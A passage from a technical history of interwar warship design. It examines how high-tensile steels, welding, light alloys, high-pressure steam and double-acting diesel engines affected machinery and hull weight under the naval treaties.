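| D steel, closer stiffeners | 0.36 in | 16 in | 20.6 lb | 15% |

Because waves bend a hull both ways, a saving of 15 per cent is more realistic than 23, and even the lower figure assumes lengthwise stiffeners. With transverse frames at the same spacing, the plating buckles at only about a quarter of the stress, so strong steel was more useful in a hull with lengthwise framing.

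The allowance for rust lowered the saving further, because it was the same whatever the strength of the steel. If the allowance is a sixteenth of an inch, for example, D steel saves 24 per cent of the weight of a half-inch plate in tension, instead of 27. On a quarter-inch plate the saving is only 20 per cent, so destroyers, with their thin plating, had less to gain than larger ships. An engineer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1929 suggested that better protection against corrosion would let designers reduce the allowance.

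The same engineer thought that stronger steel and more careful design together might save 10 per cent of the metal in a 10,000-ton ship, or 500 to 600 tons. This was one part of a larger estimate for all the new methods. He expected a considerable increase in cost. The figure looks reasonable beside the plate example, but some of the saving would come from leaving out unnecessary metal and using lower safety factors where designers knew the stresses well.

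### The steels that navies used

In August 1941 a Canadian naval officer sent steel plate samples to a government laboratory in Ottawa and asked whether the steel was suitable for destroyers. According to the Bureau of Mines' *An Examination of Steel Ship-Plate for Destroyers* (1941), the samples broke at about 67,000 pounds per square inch. That was enough for the US Navy's medium grade but far below the 37 to 44 tons per square inch (about 83,000 to 99,000 pounds) that the Canadian navy specified for D quality. The laboratory explained that more carbon would strengthen the steel but make it less ductile, while more than 1 per cent of manganese would strengthen it with little loss of ductility or weldability.

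Several navies' strong hull steels relied on manganese for this reason. Most of the strengths in the table are averages that Nathan Okun, a specialist in naval armour, compiled for NavWeaps' *Column Header Definitions*. The figures for American high-tensile steel are the minimums that the Canadian laboratory quoted.

| Steel | Composition, apart from iron | Yield strength (lb per sq in) | Tensile strength (lb per sq in) | Users |
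|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steel | Carbon, some manganese | 35,000–45,000 | 53,000–68,000 | All navies |
| HT (older high-tensile steel) | Carbon, with a little nickel in the first versions | 47,000 | 78,000 | Britain and others |
| D quality, or Ducol (Japanese version: DS) | Manganese and silicon; up to 0.30% carbon in D quality | 55,000 | 89,000 | Britain, Japan, Italy |
| American high-tensile steel | Up to 1.45% manganese and 0.18% carbon, some vanadium | 50,000 | 90,000 | United States |
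| American special treatment steel (STS) | Roughly 3% nickel and 2% chromium | 75,000–85,000 | 110,000–125,000 | United States |
| German St 52 | Mainly manganese | 51,000 | 74,000 | Germany |

The British battleships Nelson and Rodney, which the Washington treaty specifically allowed, were early examples of ships built with D steel. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives the steel's tensile strength in these ships as 37 to 43 tons per square inch, almost the same as in the Canadian specification of 1941. The Scottish firm Colville developed D steel, which became common in British, Japanese and Italian warships. Okun rates each steel by the speed a shell needs to penetrate it, compared with the speed for good armour of the same thickness. Mild steel scores about 0.8, HT 0.85 and D steel 0.9. Because D steel resisted shells nearly as well as armour plate and cost less, the British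 also used it as light armour, in plates up to two inches thick.

German yards used less high-tensile steel than British ones. The German shipbuilding steel St 52 was named for its tensile strength of 52 kilograms per square millimetre. NavWeaps dates its naval use from 1935, when it largely replaced an older steel that was slightly stronger in tension but worse in other respects. The German navy used St 52 in large ships, torpedo boats and submarines.

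The US Navy did not use Ducol. Where ordinary high-tensile steel was not enough, it used STS, an armour steel with nearly twice the yield strength of mild steel. An STS plate that had to resist buckling could not be much thinner than a mild steel one, but a plate thick enough to stop shell fragments was also thick enough to serve as part of the hull. After 1930 American designers used STS freely for the middle of the hull above the waterline. Its nickel and chromium made it expensive, and Japan, which was short of nickel, had good reason to prefer a manganese steel.

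### Armour as part of the hull

Older cruisers had armour belts that hung on the outside of the hull and added little to its strength. The hull behind the belt needed enough plating and girders to withstand the waves on its own, and it also had to support the belt.

Captain Yuzuru Hiraga, the Japanese Navy's leading designer, tried to avoid this duplication in the light cruiser Yubari, which Sasebo Naval Arsenal completed in July 1923. He built the belt and the armoured deck into the structure, so that they helped the hull resist bending, and left out the plating behind them and some of the girders. The belt, 1.5 inches thick and 190 feet long, joined the armoured deck at its upper edge and the double bottom at its lower edge. Hiraga aimed to give the ship nearly the same guns, speed and range as the 5,500-ton Sendai class on less than 60 per cent of the displacement. The naval staff approved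 the ship in October 1921, before the Washington conference opened, so the treaty cannot have prompted the idea. Navypedia describes Yubari as a trial for features of a planned 7,500-ton scout, which became the heavy cruiser Furutaka.

The hull made up 31.2 per cent of Yubari's displacement, compared with about 38 per cent for the Sendai class, a difference of about 240 tons on a ship of 3,560 tons. This overstates the gain because some of the material that strengthened Yubari's hull now counted as armour. Yubari had 343 tons of armour, twice as much as a Sendai, and armour made up about 10 per cent of its displacement, compared with 3 per cent for a Sendai. Hull and armour together come to about 41 per cent for both designs, so Hiraga roughly tripled armour's share of displacement without increasing the combined share. Yubari was also shorter than the Sendais, and a short hull needs less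 steel to resist bending, so size explains some of the improvement.

Yubari was 419 tons heavier when completed than its design displacement of 3,141 tons, an overrun of 13 per cent, for reasons that remain unknown. The excess was greater than the whole apparent saving on the hull. The ship floated about a foot deeper than planned and reached 34.8 knots on trial rather than 35.5. Its range at 14 knots was 3,310 nautical miles instead of the intended 5,000. The Japanese Navy nevertheless used many of Yubari's features in its later heavy cruisers.

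The method suited only some kinds of armour. Yubari's plates were homogeneous, or equally hard all the way through, so a yard could drill them and rivet them into the structure. Thick belts usually had a very hard face to break up shells. Okun explains that drilling or welding this face weakened it, or let the plate tear loose when a shell hit. A battleship's main belt therefore could not easily serve as part of the structure, although the layer of STS behind an American belt could.

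### Strong steel or welded joints

D steel and welding each saved weight, but until the end of the 1930s designers could rarely use both in the same joint. Welding heats a narrow strip of the plate beside the joint almost to melting point, and the cold metal around the strip then cools it very quickly. The carbon and manganese in D steel make it harden when it cools this fast. The hardened strip is brittle and may crack as the weld shrinks.

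Engineers later developed a rule of thumb for the risk. Conde (1985), in *New Materials for the Marine and Offshore Industry*, gives it as the carbon equivalent, in which each symbol is the percentage of an element in the steel:

CE = C + Mn/6 + (Cr + Mo + V)/5 + (Cu + Ni)/15

The higher the result, the more the welder must preheat the plates to slow their cooling. The soft plate that the Canadian laboratory tested in 1941 comes to 0.27. D steel with the maximum 0.30 per cent of carbon and, say, 1.3 per cent of manganese comes to about 0.52. Ordinary structural steels before the most recent improvements were between 0.34 and 0.44, according to Conde. He warns that the formula is an unreliable guide to hardening, partly because it ignores silicon, which D steel contained. Still, the gap between the soft plate and D steel is large, and it fits the unexplained weld failures that Lillicrap had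 warned of in 1936.

British battleship designers had other reasons to be cautious about welding. After the First World War, the monitor HMS Terror fired 15-inch shells at the old battleship Superb, to which the Navy had fitted armour from the surrendered German battleship Baden. The armour did well, but any electric welding in the structure broke away, according to Weapons and Warfare. The bulkhead that failed in the explosive test for Ark Royal consisted of two welded three-quarter-inch layers of D1 steel, a grade of D quality. Brown could not find full records of the test, so the failure may have had nothing to do with the welds. In the King George V class battleships of the late 1930s, the Navy still riveted the main structure and underwater protection, and welded about as much of the rest as it did in cruisers.

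This made a large difference to the total saving. Suppose that welding and D steel each cut a structure's weight by 10 per cent. If a yard could use both everywhere, the structure would weigh 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of its original weight, a saving of 19 per cent. If the yard had to rivet D steel in one half of the structure and weld mild steel in the other, it would save only 10 per cent. Adding up the published figures for each method would therefore have overestimated how much weight a navy could save.

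Japan used both methods together in Mogami, whose hull cracked. During the Second World War its naval engineers compared 13 steels and found DS and the older HT much harder to weld than the best of the others. They chose a manganese-silicon steel with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent carbon and a carbon equivalent of 0.30 to 0.40. Its tensile strength was 74,000 to 85,000 pounds per square inch, somewhat below that of D steel. They welded it into submarines without defects.

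The Royal Navy's pre-war submarine steel was also unsuitable for welding, and a better one, S quality, became available only in 1943. Brown says builders used the weight saved by welding to make the plating an eighth of an inch thicker, which let the submarines dive 50 feet deeper. Both steels came too late to help any navy meet a treaty limit. Even in the 1980s, most of the steel in fixed offshore oil platforms yielded at about 51,000 pounds per square inch, slightly less than D steel. One reason was that stronger plate does not make a weld more resistant to fatigue, the gradual cracking that repeated loads cause.

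### Aluminium and magnesium

Aluminium weighs a little over a third as much as steel, but the casting alloys of the early twentieth century were too weak to replace steel under load. They broke at about 9 tons per square inch, compared with 25 to 30 for mild steel, so a part of equal strength needed three times the cross-section and weighed about the same. Duralumin, an aluminium alloy with about 3 per cent copper and smaller amounts of manganese and magnesium, was roughly as strong as mild steel, which made large weight savings possible. Aircraft makers adopted it widely.

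Light alloys are only about a third as stiff as steel, but the load at which a panel buckles rises with the cube of its thickness. An aluminium panel 44 per cent thicker than a steel one therefore buckles at the same load, and it weighs only about half as much. This made aluminium most useful for thin, lightly loaded structures such as partitions, lockers and deckhouses, where D steel saved the least weight.

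Navies made little use of aluminium before 1922. The Washington treaty gave the US Navy a reason to study it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article *Its Increasing Importance* (1928). By then, manufacturers were developing aluminium furniture for ships, and one had cast a 3,800-pound aluminium foundation for a yacht's diesel engine. The encyclopedia article *Nelson-class battleship* records that the designers of Britain's Nelson and Rodney used aluminium to save weight.

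The first American treaty cruisers each came in 1,000 tons under the limit, and aluminium cannot account for most of that. Replacing steel with duralumin of the same thickness saves about 64 per cent of the weight. To save 1,000 tons, a builder would have had to replace more than 1,500 tons of steel, about a sixth of the ship and far more than the weight of its furniture and light fittings. A saving of 100 tons, which would have meant replacing about 155 tons of steel, is more plausible.

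Saving weight high in the ship also made it harder to capsize. Removing 50 tons from 30 feet above the centre of gravity of a 10,000-ton cruiser lowers the centre of gravity by nearly two inches. The National Academies' *Lightweighting Maritime Vehicles* notes that large ships still tend to use light materials above the main deck, because this improves stability without making the hull as a whole less stiff.

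Cost kept aluminium out of many places where it would have worked. In Britain, duralumin could cost 2s. 6d. a pound when structural steel cost less than 2d. At those prices, a ton of steel cost less than £19, and the duralumin to replace it cost about £100. The builder paid over £80 extra to save about two-thirds of a ton, or roughly £125 per ton saved, not counting any difference in labour costs.

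Corrosion was a worse problem. Steel rusts visibly from the surface inwards, but duralumin could corrode inside the metal, turn brittle and fail without warning, and salt water sped this up, according to an account of early metal aircraft by Patriots Point, an American naval museum. Yards also had to rivet duralumin, as they did D steel. In 1939, when the treaty system had largely broken down, W. C. Devereux and E. V. Telfer proposed an alloy of aluminium and magnesium as a future shipbuilding material in a paper to the Institution of Naval Architects in London. A newspaper report on their paper was titled *Navalium*, after the alloy.

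Light alloys could also replace iron and steel in engines, where castings were large and many of them carried modest loads. The 1929 engineer at the U.S. Naval Institute thought, from information reaching him from Germany, that the builders of the Deutschland's diesels were probably using two such alloys on a large scale. One was silumin, which is aluminium with about 11 per cent silicon. It cast well and was more ductile than other aluminium casting alloys, but he did not think it any stronger than those already available in Britain and America. (He also listed 5 per cent iron, probably a slip for half a per cent, since that much iron would have made the alloy brittle.)

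The other was elektron, which was about 90 per cent magnesium, with varying amounts of zinc and aluminium. It was lighter than the aluminium alloys and somewhat stronger. American engineers had tried magnesium alloys for aircraft pistons, with poor results. The metal also tended to disintegrate in damp air and salt water unless a coating sealed it completely. German manufacturers sometimes coated it with zinc, and he supposed they might have found something better. He admired the enterprise of using such metals in a warship's main engines, but added that "whether it is rash can only be determined from actual experience".

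## Did high-pressure steam make machinery lighter?

Warship machinery became much lighter between the wars, but high-pressure steam was not the main reason. Navies saved far more weight with boilers that burned more oil for their size, and some with faster turbines and smaller gears. High-pressure steam mostly saved fuel, which did not count towards the standard displacement limited by the treaties. In the American Somers class of destroyers, the new high-pressure plant added 65 tons.

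### How the plant worked

A steam plant sends the same water round a closed loop. Burning oil heats the water in the boiler's tubes until it turns to steam. The steam passes through a superheater, a second set of tubes among the hot furnace gases, which heats it well above the boiling point. It expands through a high-pressure turbine and then a larger low-pressure one, pushing against rows of blades that turn the shafts. In the condenser, sea water cools the spent steam back into water, which pumps return to the boiler.

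Reduction gears connect the turbines to the propellers because the two work best at very different speeds. Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, a naval history site, gives 3,000 to 6,000 revolutions a minute for turbines and 200 to 300 for propellers. A turbine that spins faster can be smaller, because its blade speed depends on its diameter multiplied by its revolutions. The Royal Navy's chief constructor said in 1919 that gearing had also raised propeller efficiency from 40 to 60 per cent, according to Vice-Admiral Raper in *Some Reflections on the History of Steam Turbines in the Royal Navy*.

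The work that a pound of steam can do equals the heat it brings into the turbine minus the heat it carries out. Let h₁ be the heat content of the steam as it enters, h₂ its heat content as it leaves, and h_w that of the water returning to the boiler. Then, ignoring the small amount of work that the pumps need:

work per pound = h₁ − h₂

efficiency = (h₁ − h₂) / (h₁ − h_w)

Hotter steam starts with more heat. Steam at higher pressure can expand further before it reaches the condenser's low pressure, so it gives up more of its heat as work. The table shows the results of these formulas for the steam of several ships, using standard steam tables and assuming perfect turbines. One horsepower for one hour is 2,545 British thermal units (Btu).

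| Ships | Pressure (lb per sq in) | Temperature | Ideal work per pound of steam | Ideal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British V and W destroyers, First World War | 250 | 406°F (no superheat) | 350 Btu | 31% |
| British destroyers, about 1930 | 300 | 625°F | 415 Btu | 33% |
| USS Farragut | 400 | 648°F | 435 Btu | 34% |
| HMS Acheron | 500 | 750°F | 470 Btu | 36% |
| USS Somers | 600 | 850°F | 510 Btu | 37.5% |
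| German Narvik-class destroyer | 1,100 | 930°F | 560 Btu | 40% |

A pound of the Somers's steam could do 23 per cent more work than a pound of steam in a British destroyer of 1930. But it took more heat to make, so the fuel needed for a given power fell by only about 12 per cent.

The effect on weight is harder to predict. A plant that needs less steam can have smaller pipes and a smaller condenser, and one that burns less fuel can have a smaller boiler. Higher pressure, however, calls for thicker metal. A cylinder of diameter D, holding steam at pressure p, needs walls of thickness

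t = pD / 2σ

where σ is the permitted stress. If σ is 12,000 pounds per square inch, a 50-inch boiler drum needs walls 0.63 inches thick at 300 pounds pressure and 1.25 inches at 600. At the lower pressures this mattered less than the formula suggests, because drums already needed thick plate to hold the ends of the tubes.

Engineers turned to higher steam pressure partly because they had few other options. *A Marine Installation Employing High Pressure Steam*, a Royal Navy paper on the Clyde river steamer King George V, explains that the strength of metals limited the temperature at the turbine inlet, while limits on space and weight ruled out much cooler exhaust steam. The steamer generated steam at 550 pounds per square inch and ran well on its first trials in 1926. The paper found no insurmountable difficulty, but left open whether better economy would justify the extra weight and cost.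 Raper records that the ship's boilers later failed one after another, which damaged the idea's reputation. The boilers were not working hard by naval standards, since they had about 1.5 square feet of heating surface per shaft horsepower, more than twice as much as those of a British destroyer of the mid-1930s.

### The weights in 1928

*Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, which appeared in the Royal Navy's series *Papers on Engineering Subjects* (1928), gives a baseline. The main items, in pounds per shaft horsepower, were:

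| Part | Battleship | Battlecruiser | Cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 18.3 | 17.0 | 13.1 |
| Turbines | 10.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Gearing | 11.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Condensers | 4.9 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Propellers and shafting | 13.2 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| Complete plant, including pipes and other items | about 102 | about 84 | about 46 |
| Propeller revolutions per minute | 160 | 210 | 300 |

A destroyer leader, a large destroyer that led a flotilla, had about 34 or 35 pounds of machinery per shaft horsepower. The cruiser's figures agree well with other evidence. At 5.0 pounds per shaft horsepower, the turbines of the 80,000-horsepower Kent class would weigh 179 tons. A former head of naval engineering later published weights for them that total about 176 tons.

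The 1928 paper discusses six ways to reduce these weights and concludes that "a definite penalty has always to be paid for weight cutting". Burning more oil in each boiler wore the boilers out sooner, and going from a cruiser's rate to a destroyer's saved only one pound per shaft horsepower, or 36 tons in the Kent class. Propeller speed directly affected about 40 per cent of the machinery's weight, and faster propellers would allow lighter shafts and gears but would waste power. A smaller condenser might prevent the ship from reaching full power in warm seas. Light pumps and fans were less efficient and less reliable, and the strongest alloy steels needed heat treatment that makers could not apply evenly to large parts.

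The paper was too pessimistic about boilers. According to it, designers had almost reached the limit on how hard they could force a boiler and on the length of flame from an oil sprayer. Within about a decade, the Navy fitted a partition in the steam drum of a destroyer's boiler to improve the flow of water, and ran the boiler for long periods at about 50 per cent above its normal full power without damage. The largest sprayers went from burning 900 pounds of oil an hour to about a ton.

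### Fuel outside the limit

The same 1928 paper pointed out that the treaty made efficiency harder to justify. A plant that uses less fuel at full power may need larger turbines, or equipment to heat the air and water entering the boiler, and all of that weight counted towards the limit.

The Royal Navy, for example, fitted the destroyer HMS Decoy with air preheaters, which use hot funnel gases to warm the air for the furnace. According to *Recent Developments in the Design of Machinery for Destroyers*, a Royal Navy paper from the 1930s, they raised boiler efficiency at full power by about 3½ per cent and added about three tons to each of the ship's three boilers, or about nine tons in all. If the improvement held at all speeds, a ship that normally carried 450 tons of fuel could have carried about 16 tons less and gone just as far. It would have put to sea about seven tons lighter, but its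 displacement under the treaty, which excluded fuel, would have risen by about nine tons.

The Navy decided against preheaters for most destroyers, partly because of treaty tonnage, but also because they put weight high in the ship, were hard to fit under the deck and needed about 50 per cent more fan power. Most cruisers and larger ships had them. But designers rejected economizers, which use waste heat to warm the boiler's water, mainly because they weighed more.

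The treaty also influenced the speed at which British ships were most efficient. Kingcome (1949), in *Marine Engineering in the Royal Navy*, explains that designers aimed for the best efficiency at full power, even though warships spent most of their time at much lower speeds. Boilers, pipes and turbines have to be large enough for the steam used at full power, so using less steam at that power made them lighter. A turbine designed for a lower power would have used less fuel on most voyages, but the plant would have been heavier and bulkier. Kingcome, a former Engineer-in-Chief of the Fleet, had an interest in blaming the treaty for his department's choices, but the 1928 paper had already described the same conflict.

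### Britain: lighter machinery without high pressure

British steam pressures and temperatures rose slowly. New ships of the early 1920s had superheaters, and the battleship Nelson used steam at 250 pounds per square inch and 575°F. By 1928 this had risen to 300 pounds and 625°F. When war broke out in 1939, large ships were using 400 pounds and 700°F, but destroyers, the usual place to try new machinery, were still at 300 pounds and 650°F.

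Machinery weights fell much faster. Kingcome gives the horsepower obtained from each ton of main engines and boilers, which converts to these weights:

| Type | Older ships | Modern ships (1949) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ships | Hood, 66 lb per shaft horsepower | 37 lb | 43% |
| Cruisers | Small "D" class, 47 lb | 30 lb | 36% |
| Destroyers | V class, 29 lb | 24 lb | 19% |

These weights leave out some of the equipment in the 1928 totals, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The modern figures also reflect wartime improvements. As a rough comparison, an 80,000-horsepower cruiser plant would have fallen from about 1,670 tons to about 1,070, saving about 600 tons.

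Kingcome credits boilers with most of the improvement. Nelson's boilers produced 0.92 pounds of steam an hour per pound of boiler weight, while later types produced between 1.24 and 1.74. Turbines and gears contributed less. A newer set of turbines and gears with the same power as one of the Kent's four sets was about 15 tons lighter, a saving of about 60 tons for the whole ship.

Rebuilding old battleships brought larger gains. New machinery for the Queen Elizabeth, completed in 1940, weighed 1,570 tons instead of 3,080 for the same 80,000 horsepower, and used 9.4 pounds of steam per horsepower-hour instead of 12.8. However, much of the gain came from technology that the Navy already had in 1922, because the original plant predated the First World War and had neither gears nor superheaters.

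Destroyer machinery became lighter in many small steps. The V and W classes had 35.2 pounds of machinery per shaft horsepower, and the first post-war classes, with higher pressure and superheated steam, had about 33. New gear teeth that could carry heavier loads later saved 8 tons per ship, and a new system of feed pumps saved 6.3 tons. In HMS Exmouth, the boiler with ordinary riveted drums was about 220 pounds lighter than one with solid forged drums, although engineers had expected forged drums to save more than a ton per boiler. In the G class, a better layout shortened the machinery spaces from 126 feet to just under 118, which allowed a shorter, lighter ship that needed less power.

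### HMS Acheron

The Navy tried a much larger step in the destroyer Acheron, which received an experimental plant that worked at 500 pounds and 750°F. Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that Acheron reached 35.3 knots on trial with 34,400 shaft horsepower, and burned 0.608 pounds of oil per shaft horsepower-hour. Its sister ships burned 0.81 pounds, which at full power came to about three more tons of oil an hour. Hansard (1934) records the First Lord of the Admiralty telling Parliament that no warship had yet used less fuel at full power.

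Pressure and temperature cannot explain all of that 25 per cent saving. In a perfect plant they would have cut fuel by only about 8 per cent, so much of the rest probably came from other differences in the machinery. The accounts of Acheron do not give the weight of its machinery, so the ship is useful evidence about fuel but not about treaty tonnage.

Acheron's high-pressure turbines gave continual trouble in service. Raper attributes this to rapid temperature changes when the ship slowed from high speed. The Navy had not tested the machinery ashore, and soon after the trials it sent the ship to the Mediterranean with its flotilla. By the time the faults were clear, a financial crisis had left no money to correct them. Ingram and Peile (1951), in *Boiler and Turbine Testing*, argue that tests on land would have revealed the problems and brought high-pressure steam into British warships much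 earlier. The paper on destroyer machinery supports this, since it reports no inherent objection to the high pressure. The drawbacks it lists came from the plant's many turbines, which complicated the piping, lost feed water and made more work for the crew.

When Britain began to rearm, the Admiralty went back to raising steam pressure in small steps because of its experience with Acheron. Kingcome defends the decision as a way to avoid risk when war was likely. The choice was reasonable for weight, given how much the Navy saved at moderate pressures, but it left British ships using more fuel. Raper writes that when British and American ships began to operate together in 1942, the Admiralty received reports from all over the world that British ships had poor endurance by comparison.

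### The United States: from Farragut to Somers

American destroyers began the 1930s with fairly conservative machinery. According to History of War's *Mahan Class Destroyers*, the Farragut class had Parsons turbines, built under licence, that ran at 3,460 revolutions a minute on steam at 400 pounds per square inch and 648°F. The next design, the Mahan class, kept the pressure but raised the temperature to 700°F. The Navy had planned for 850°F but lowered it because of possible problems with lubricating oil.

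The more important change in the Mahans was turbine speed. Their high-pressure turbines, by General Electric, ran at 5,820 revolutions a minute and had a tenth as many blades, each stronger. Turbines this fast needed double-reduction gears, which slow the shaft in two stages. In the 1920s, British shipbuilders had given up on these gears as unreliable, although American engineers had solved the early problems by 1918. Kingcome thought an improved version of the gears probably did more than anything else to make the American programme succeed.

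The established destroyer builders were unwilling to make the new machinery, so the US Navy brought in the design firm Gibbs & Cox and placed its first orders with yards that did not build turbines. General Electric and Westinghouse made equipment for power stations, where hotter steam was normal. In 1928 the average British power station used steam at 720°F, nearly 100 degrees hotter than the Royal Navy's. American designers could draw on power-station experience, while the Admiralty still relied on marine engine builders.

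The Somers class went further, but its published steam figures conflict. The Destroyer History Foundation lists 565 pounds and 730°F among the ships' particulars, but its description of the class gives 600 pounds and 850°F. The second pair is much more likely to be the boiler design. Kingcome describes an American destroyer plant of 52,000 shaft horsepower, the same power as the Somers class, in which steam entered the turbine at 825°F. Steam loses some heat and pressure in the pipes, so that figure fits well with 850°F at the boiler. Such losses might explain the 565 pounds, but they would not lower the temperature to 730°F.

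The new plant added 65 tons to each Somers, or 2.8 pounds per shaft horsepower. That was 3.5 per cent of the 1,850 tons that the 1930 treaty allowed a destroyer. The ships carried 619 tons of fuel, so the plant had to cut consumption by about 9.5 per cent to offset the weight of the extra machinery. The ideal saving compared with Farragut's steam is 8 or 9 per cent, and the real one may have been larger. At full load, the fuel saving therefore came close to offsetting the added weight, but all 65 tons counted toward the treaty limit. The new boilers could share a single funnel, which freed some deck space and, with other changes, made room for a third set of torpedo tubes on the centreline.

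In a rough comparison of large ships, high-pressure steam gave the later battleship Iowa no obvious weight advantage over a British ship with much more modest steam conditions. According to Naval Gazing, Iowa's machinery weighed 4,444 tons and produced 212,000 horsepower, or about 47 pounds per horsepower, with steam at 600 pounds per square inch and 850°F. Kingcome's figure for a modern British large ship is 37 pounds per horsepower for engines and boilers alone. If the remaining equipment added the same proportion as in a V-class destroyer, the complete British plant would come to about 45 pounds per horsepower.

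### Germany: the highest pressures

The German navy wanted high-pressure steam to save weight and fuel. NavWeaps lists lighter machinery first among the programme's aims, ahead of smaller engine rooms, longer range and quicker response. Older German boilers worked at 15 to 20 atmospheres, while the new ones were to work at 60 to 125 (roughly 850 to 1,800 pounds per square inch), with steam at 450 to 475°C (842 to 887°F). The most extreme type was the Benson boiler, in which a pump forces water through the tubes instead of letting it circulate naturally.

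The boilers in these plants held so little water that their pressure and water level changed too quickly for a crew to manage by hand, and the navy had to add automatic controls for air, fuel and water. The boilers also needed very pure water, which required more pumps, tanks and piping to remove air and salt. Small leaks of salt water could slowly damage the system and cause a serious failure much later.

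Germany did little testing on land. It installed early plants in several merchant ships, including the liner Potsdam, which used steam at 1,300 pounds per square inch and 875°F, but the results came too late to influence the first warships. Crews had to discover the faults themselves, and the navy was growing so quickly that experienced engineers rarely stayed long in one ship. Destroyers and torpedo boats, which received the new machinery first, broke down often. Heavy cruisers did better, and battleships did best. NavWeaps adds that the diesel engines in other German ships gave much less trouble, though they produced less power for their weight.

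NavWeaps does not give weights per shaft horsepower, so it is hard to tell whether the German plants achieved their first aim. The evidence on space and steam consumption is not encouraging. After the war the British examined a Narvik-class destroyer that used steam at 1,100 pounds per square inch and 930°F. Kingcome found that its machinery spaces were longer than those of the corresponding British destroyer and that it consumed more steam, although in theory each pound of its steam could do about a third more work than steam in the British destroyers of 1930.

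The battleships Bismarck and Tirpitz had more reliable machinery partly because it was heavier. Their designers originally planned to use turbo-electric drive, in which turbines generate electricity for motors on the propeller shafts. When the navy dropped that idea, it used the spare weight and space to build a stronger steam plant. The German ships with the least weight to spare broke down most, which is the penalty the British paper had warned of in 1928.

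### Bowen, Pitrof and the American result

For decades the accepted view was that high-pressure steam had been a great American success. That view came mainly from Harold Bowen, who led the US Navy's Bureau of Engineering from 1935 to 1939 and pushed the new machinery through against strong opposition. Bowen expected a war across the Pacific, far from American bases, and promised that the machinery would greatly increase the ships' range. During the Second World War, *Time* magazine called the turbines invaluable. The publisher's summary of Bowen's book *Ships, Machinery and Mossback* (1954) credits him with innovations that "enabled our Navy to fight so successfully" in that war.

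In *Too Far on a Whim* (2024), the historian Pitrof disputes this account. He treats Bowen as a partisan witness and relies instead on the Navy's records. According to a review in The National Interest, *Naval History's Hidden Lesson* (2024), Pitrof finds that the new plants increased range by only about two-thirds as much as Bowen had forecast. Bowen based his forecast on power stations and merchant ships, which run steadily at economical speeds. But warships in a combat zone often had to hurry, and their captains kept spare boilers and engines running in case of damage.

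The range of the Mahan class depended heavily on speed. In wartime condition the ships could steam 6,940 nautical miles at 12 knots but only 4,360 at 20 knots, 37 per cent less. A range forecast based on economical cruising would therefore have been far too high for a fleet steaming at higher speed, whatever steam pressure it used.

High-pressure steam may still have saved fuel. The abstract of Pitrof's dissertation, *Too Far on a Whim to Walk Back on a Hunch*, states that it improved the range of American warships. However, his publisher lists smaller operational ranges among its drawbacks, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The British reports of 1942 also point to an American advantage, but they do not show how much of it came from steam pressure, because American ships also had better gears and faster turbines.

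The dispute over production is more damaging to Bowen. Pitrof's earlier thesis, *Adapting to Innovation* (2013), argues from archival research that the Navy paid too little attention after 1938 to how difficult the new turbines were to supply, which caused severe bottlenecks in wartime destroyer building. The Navy and its contractors had to intervene forcefully to clear the bottlenecks. Ships that fell short of their promised range also had to refuel more often, so the fleet needed more tankers, which competed with warships for steel and shipyard space.

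Bowen had also proposed steam at 1,200 pounds for new battleships before the 600-pound plants had been proven at sea. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on ship design, reviewed the matter in late 1938 and concluded that the Navy had "gone too far on a whim to walk back on a hunch".

In October 1939 the Navy moved Bowen to its research laboratory during a reorganisation that, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Faulty Design* (1939), followed the discovery of faults in twelve new destroyers. The article does not blame their steam plants, and the head of the construction bureau also lost his post. Kingcome, who had no part in the American dispute, thought war experience had fully justified the new machinery. But he was judging its performance at sea, while Pitrof's strongest evidence concerns how long the ships took to get to sea.

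## Did diesel engines save weight?

Diesel engines probably saved the German Deutschland class little or no weight. They were about half as heavy for their power as merchant ship diesels, but that only made them roughly as light as the steam machinery in other navies' cruisers. Their clear advantage was that they burned about half as much oil per horsepower as an ordinary steam plant, so the three ships of the class could go much further than steam cruisers.

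### Firing on both sides of the piston

A diesel engine compresses air in a cylinder until the air is hot enough to ignite oil, which an injector sprays in near the end of the compression stroke. The burning gas then drives the piston back. In a four-stroke engine, the piston needs two more strokes to push out the burnt gas and draw in fresh air, so each cylinder fires once every two turns of the crankshaft. In a two-stroke engine, the piston uncovers openings in the cylinder wall at the end of the power stroke, and a blower forces fresh air through to replace the burnt gas, so each cylinder can fire once every turn.

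In most engines the gas pushes on only one side of the piston. A double-acting cylinder is closed at both ends and burns fuel alternately above and below the piston. As the gas above drives the piston down, the piston compresses the air beneath it, and the next firing drives the piston back up. A double-acting two-stroke cylinder therefore fires twice in each turn of the crankshaft, four times as often as an ordinary four-stroke cylinder.

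The power of such an engine is

P = p × V × n

where p is the average pressure that drives the pistons, V is the volume in which the engine burns fuel during each turn, and n is the number of turns per second. The Deutschland's engines had nine cylinders, each 42 centimetres wide with a stroke of 58 centimetres. According to Pearce, in *MAN Double-Acting Diesel Marine Engines*, V was 1,382 litres, counting both ends of each cylinder. At 450 revolutions a minute and a pressure of 5.2 kilograms per square centimetre, the formula gives about 7,200 horsepower, close to the rated 7,100. The same cylinders in an ordinary four-stroke engine would have produced about 1,900 horsepower at that pressure and speed.

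Firing below the piston as well as above it required extra parts, so weight per horsepower did not fall by three-quarters. The piston rod passed through the lower combustion chamber, so it needed a gas-tight seal and a sliding block, called a crosshead, to keep it straight. The piston needed oil cooling because it had fire on both sides. The blowers also used 18 to 20 per cent of the engines' power, according to *Erfahrungen der ehemaligen Kriegsmarine bei der Entwicklung schnelllaufender Schnellbootmotoren* (Brandes, 2014). Brandes, who had been in charge of machinery design in the German navy's construction office, wrote it largely from memory in 1955.

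### From a battleship engine to the Deutschland

The engines came from MAN, the firm that had helped Rudolf Diesel build his first engine in the 1890s. In August 1909 MAN offered to develop diesels for warships, with fairly small ones in mind. The navy's head of machinery replied that he had no interest in anything below 2,000 horsepower per cylinder (Haaker 2014, *Langsamlaufende, doppeltwirkende Zweitakt-Dieselmotoren in der deutschen Handelsflotte*). As recently as 1901, the most powerful diesel cylinder had produced 30 horsepower.

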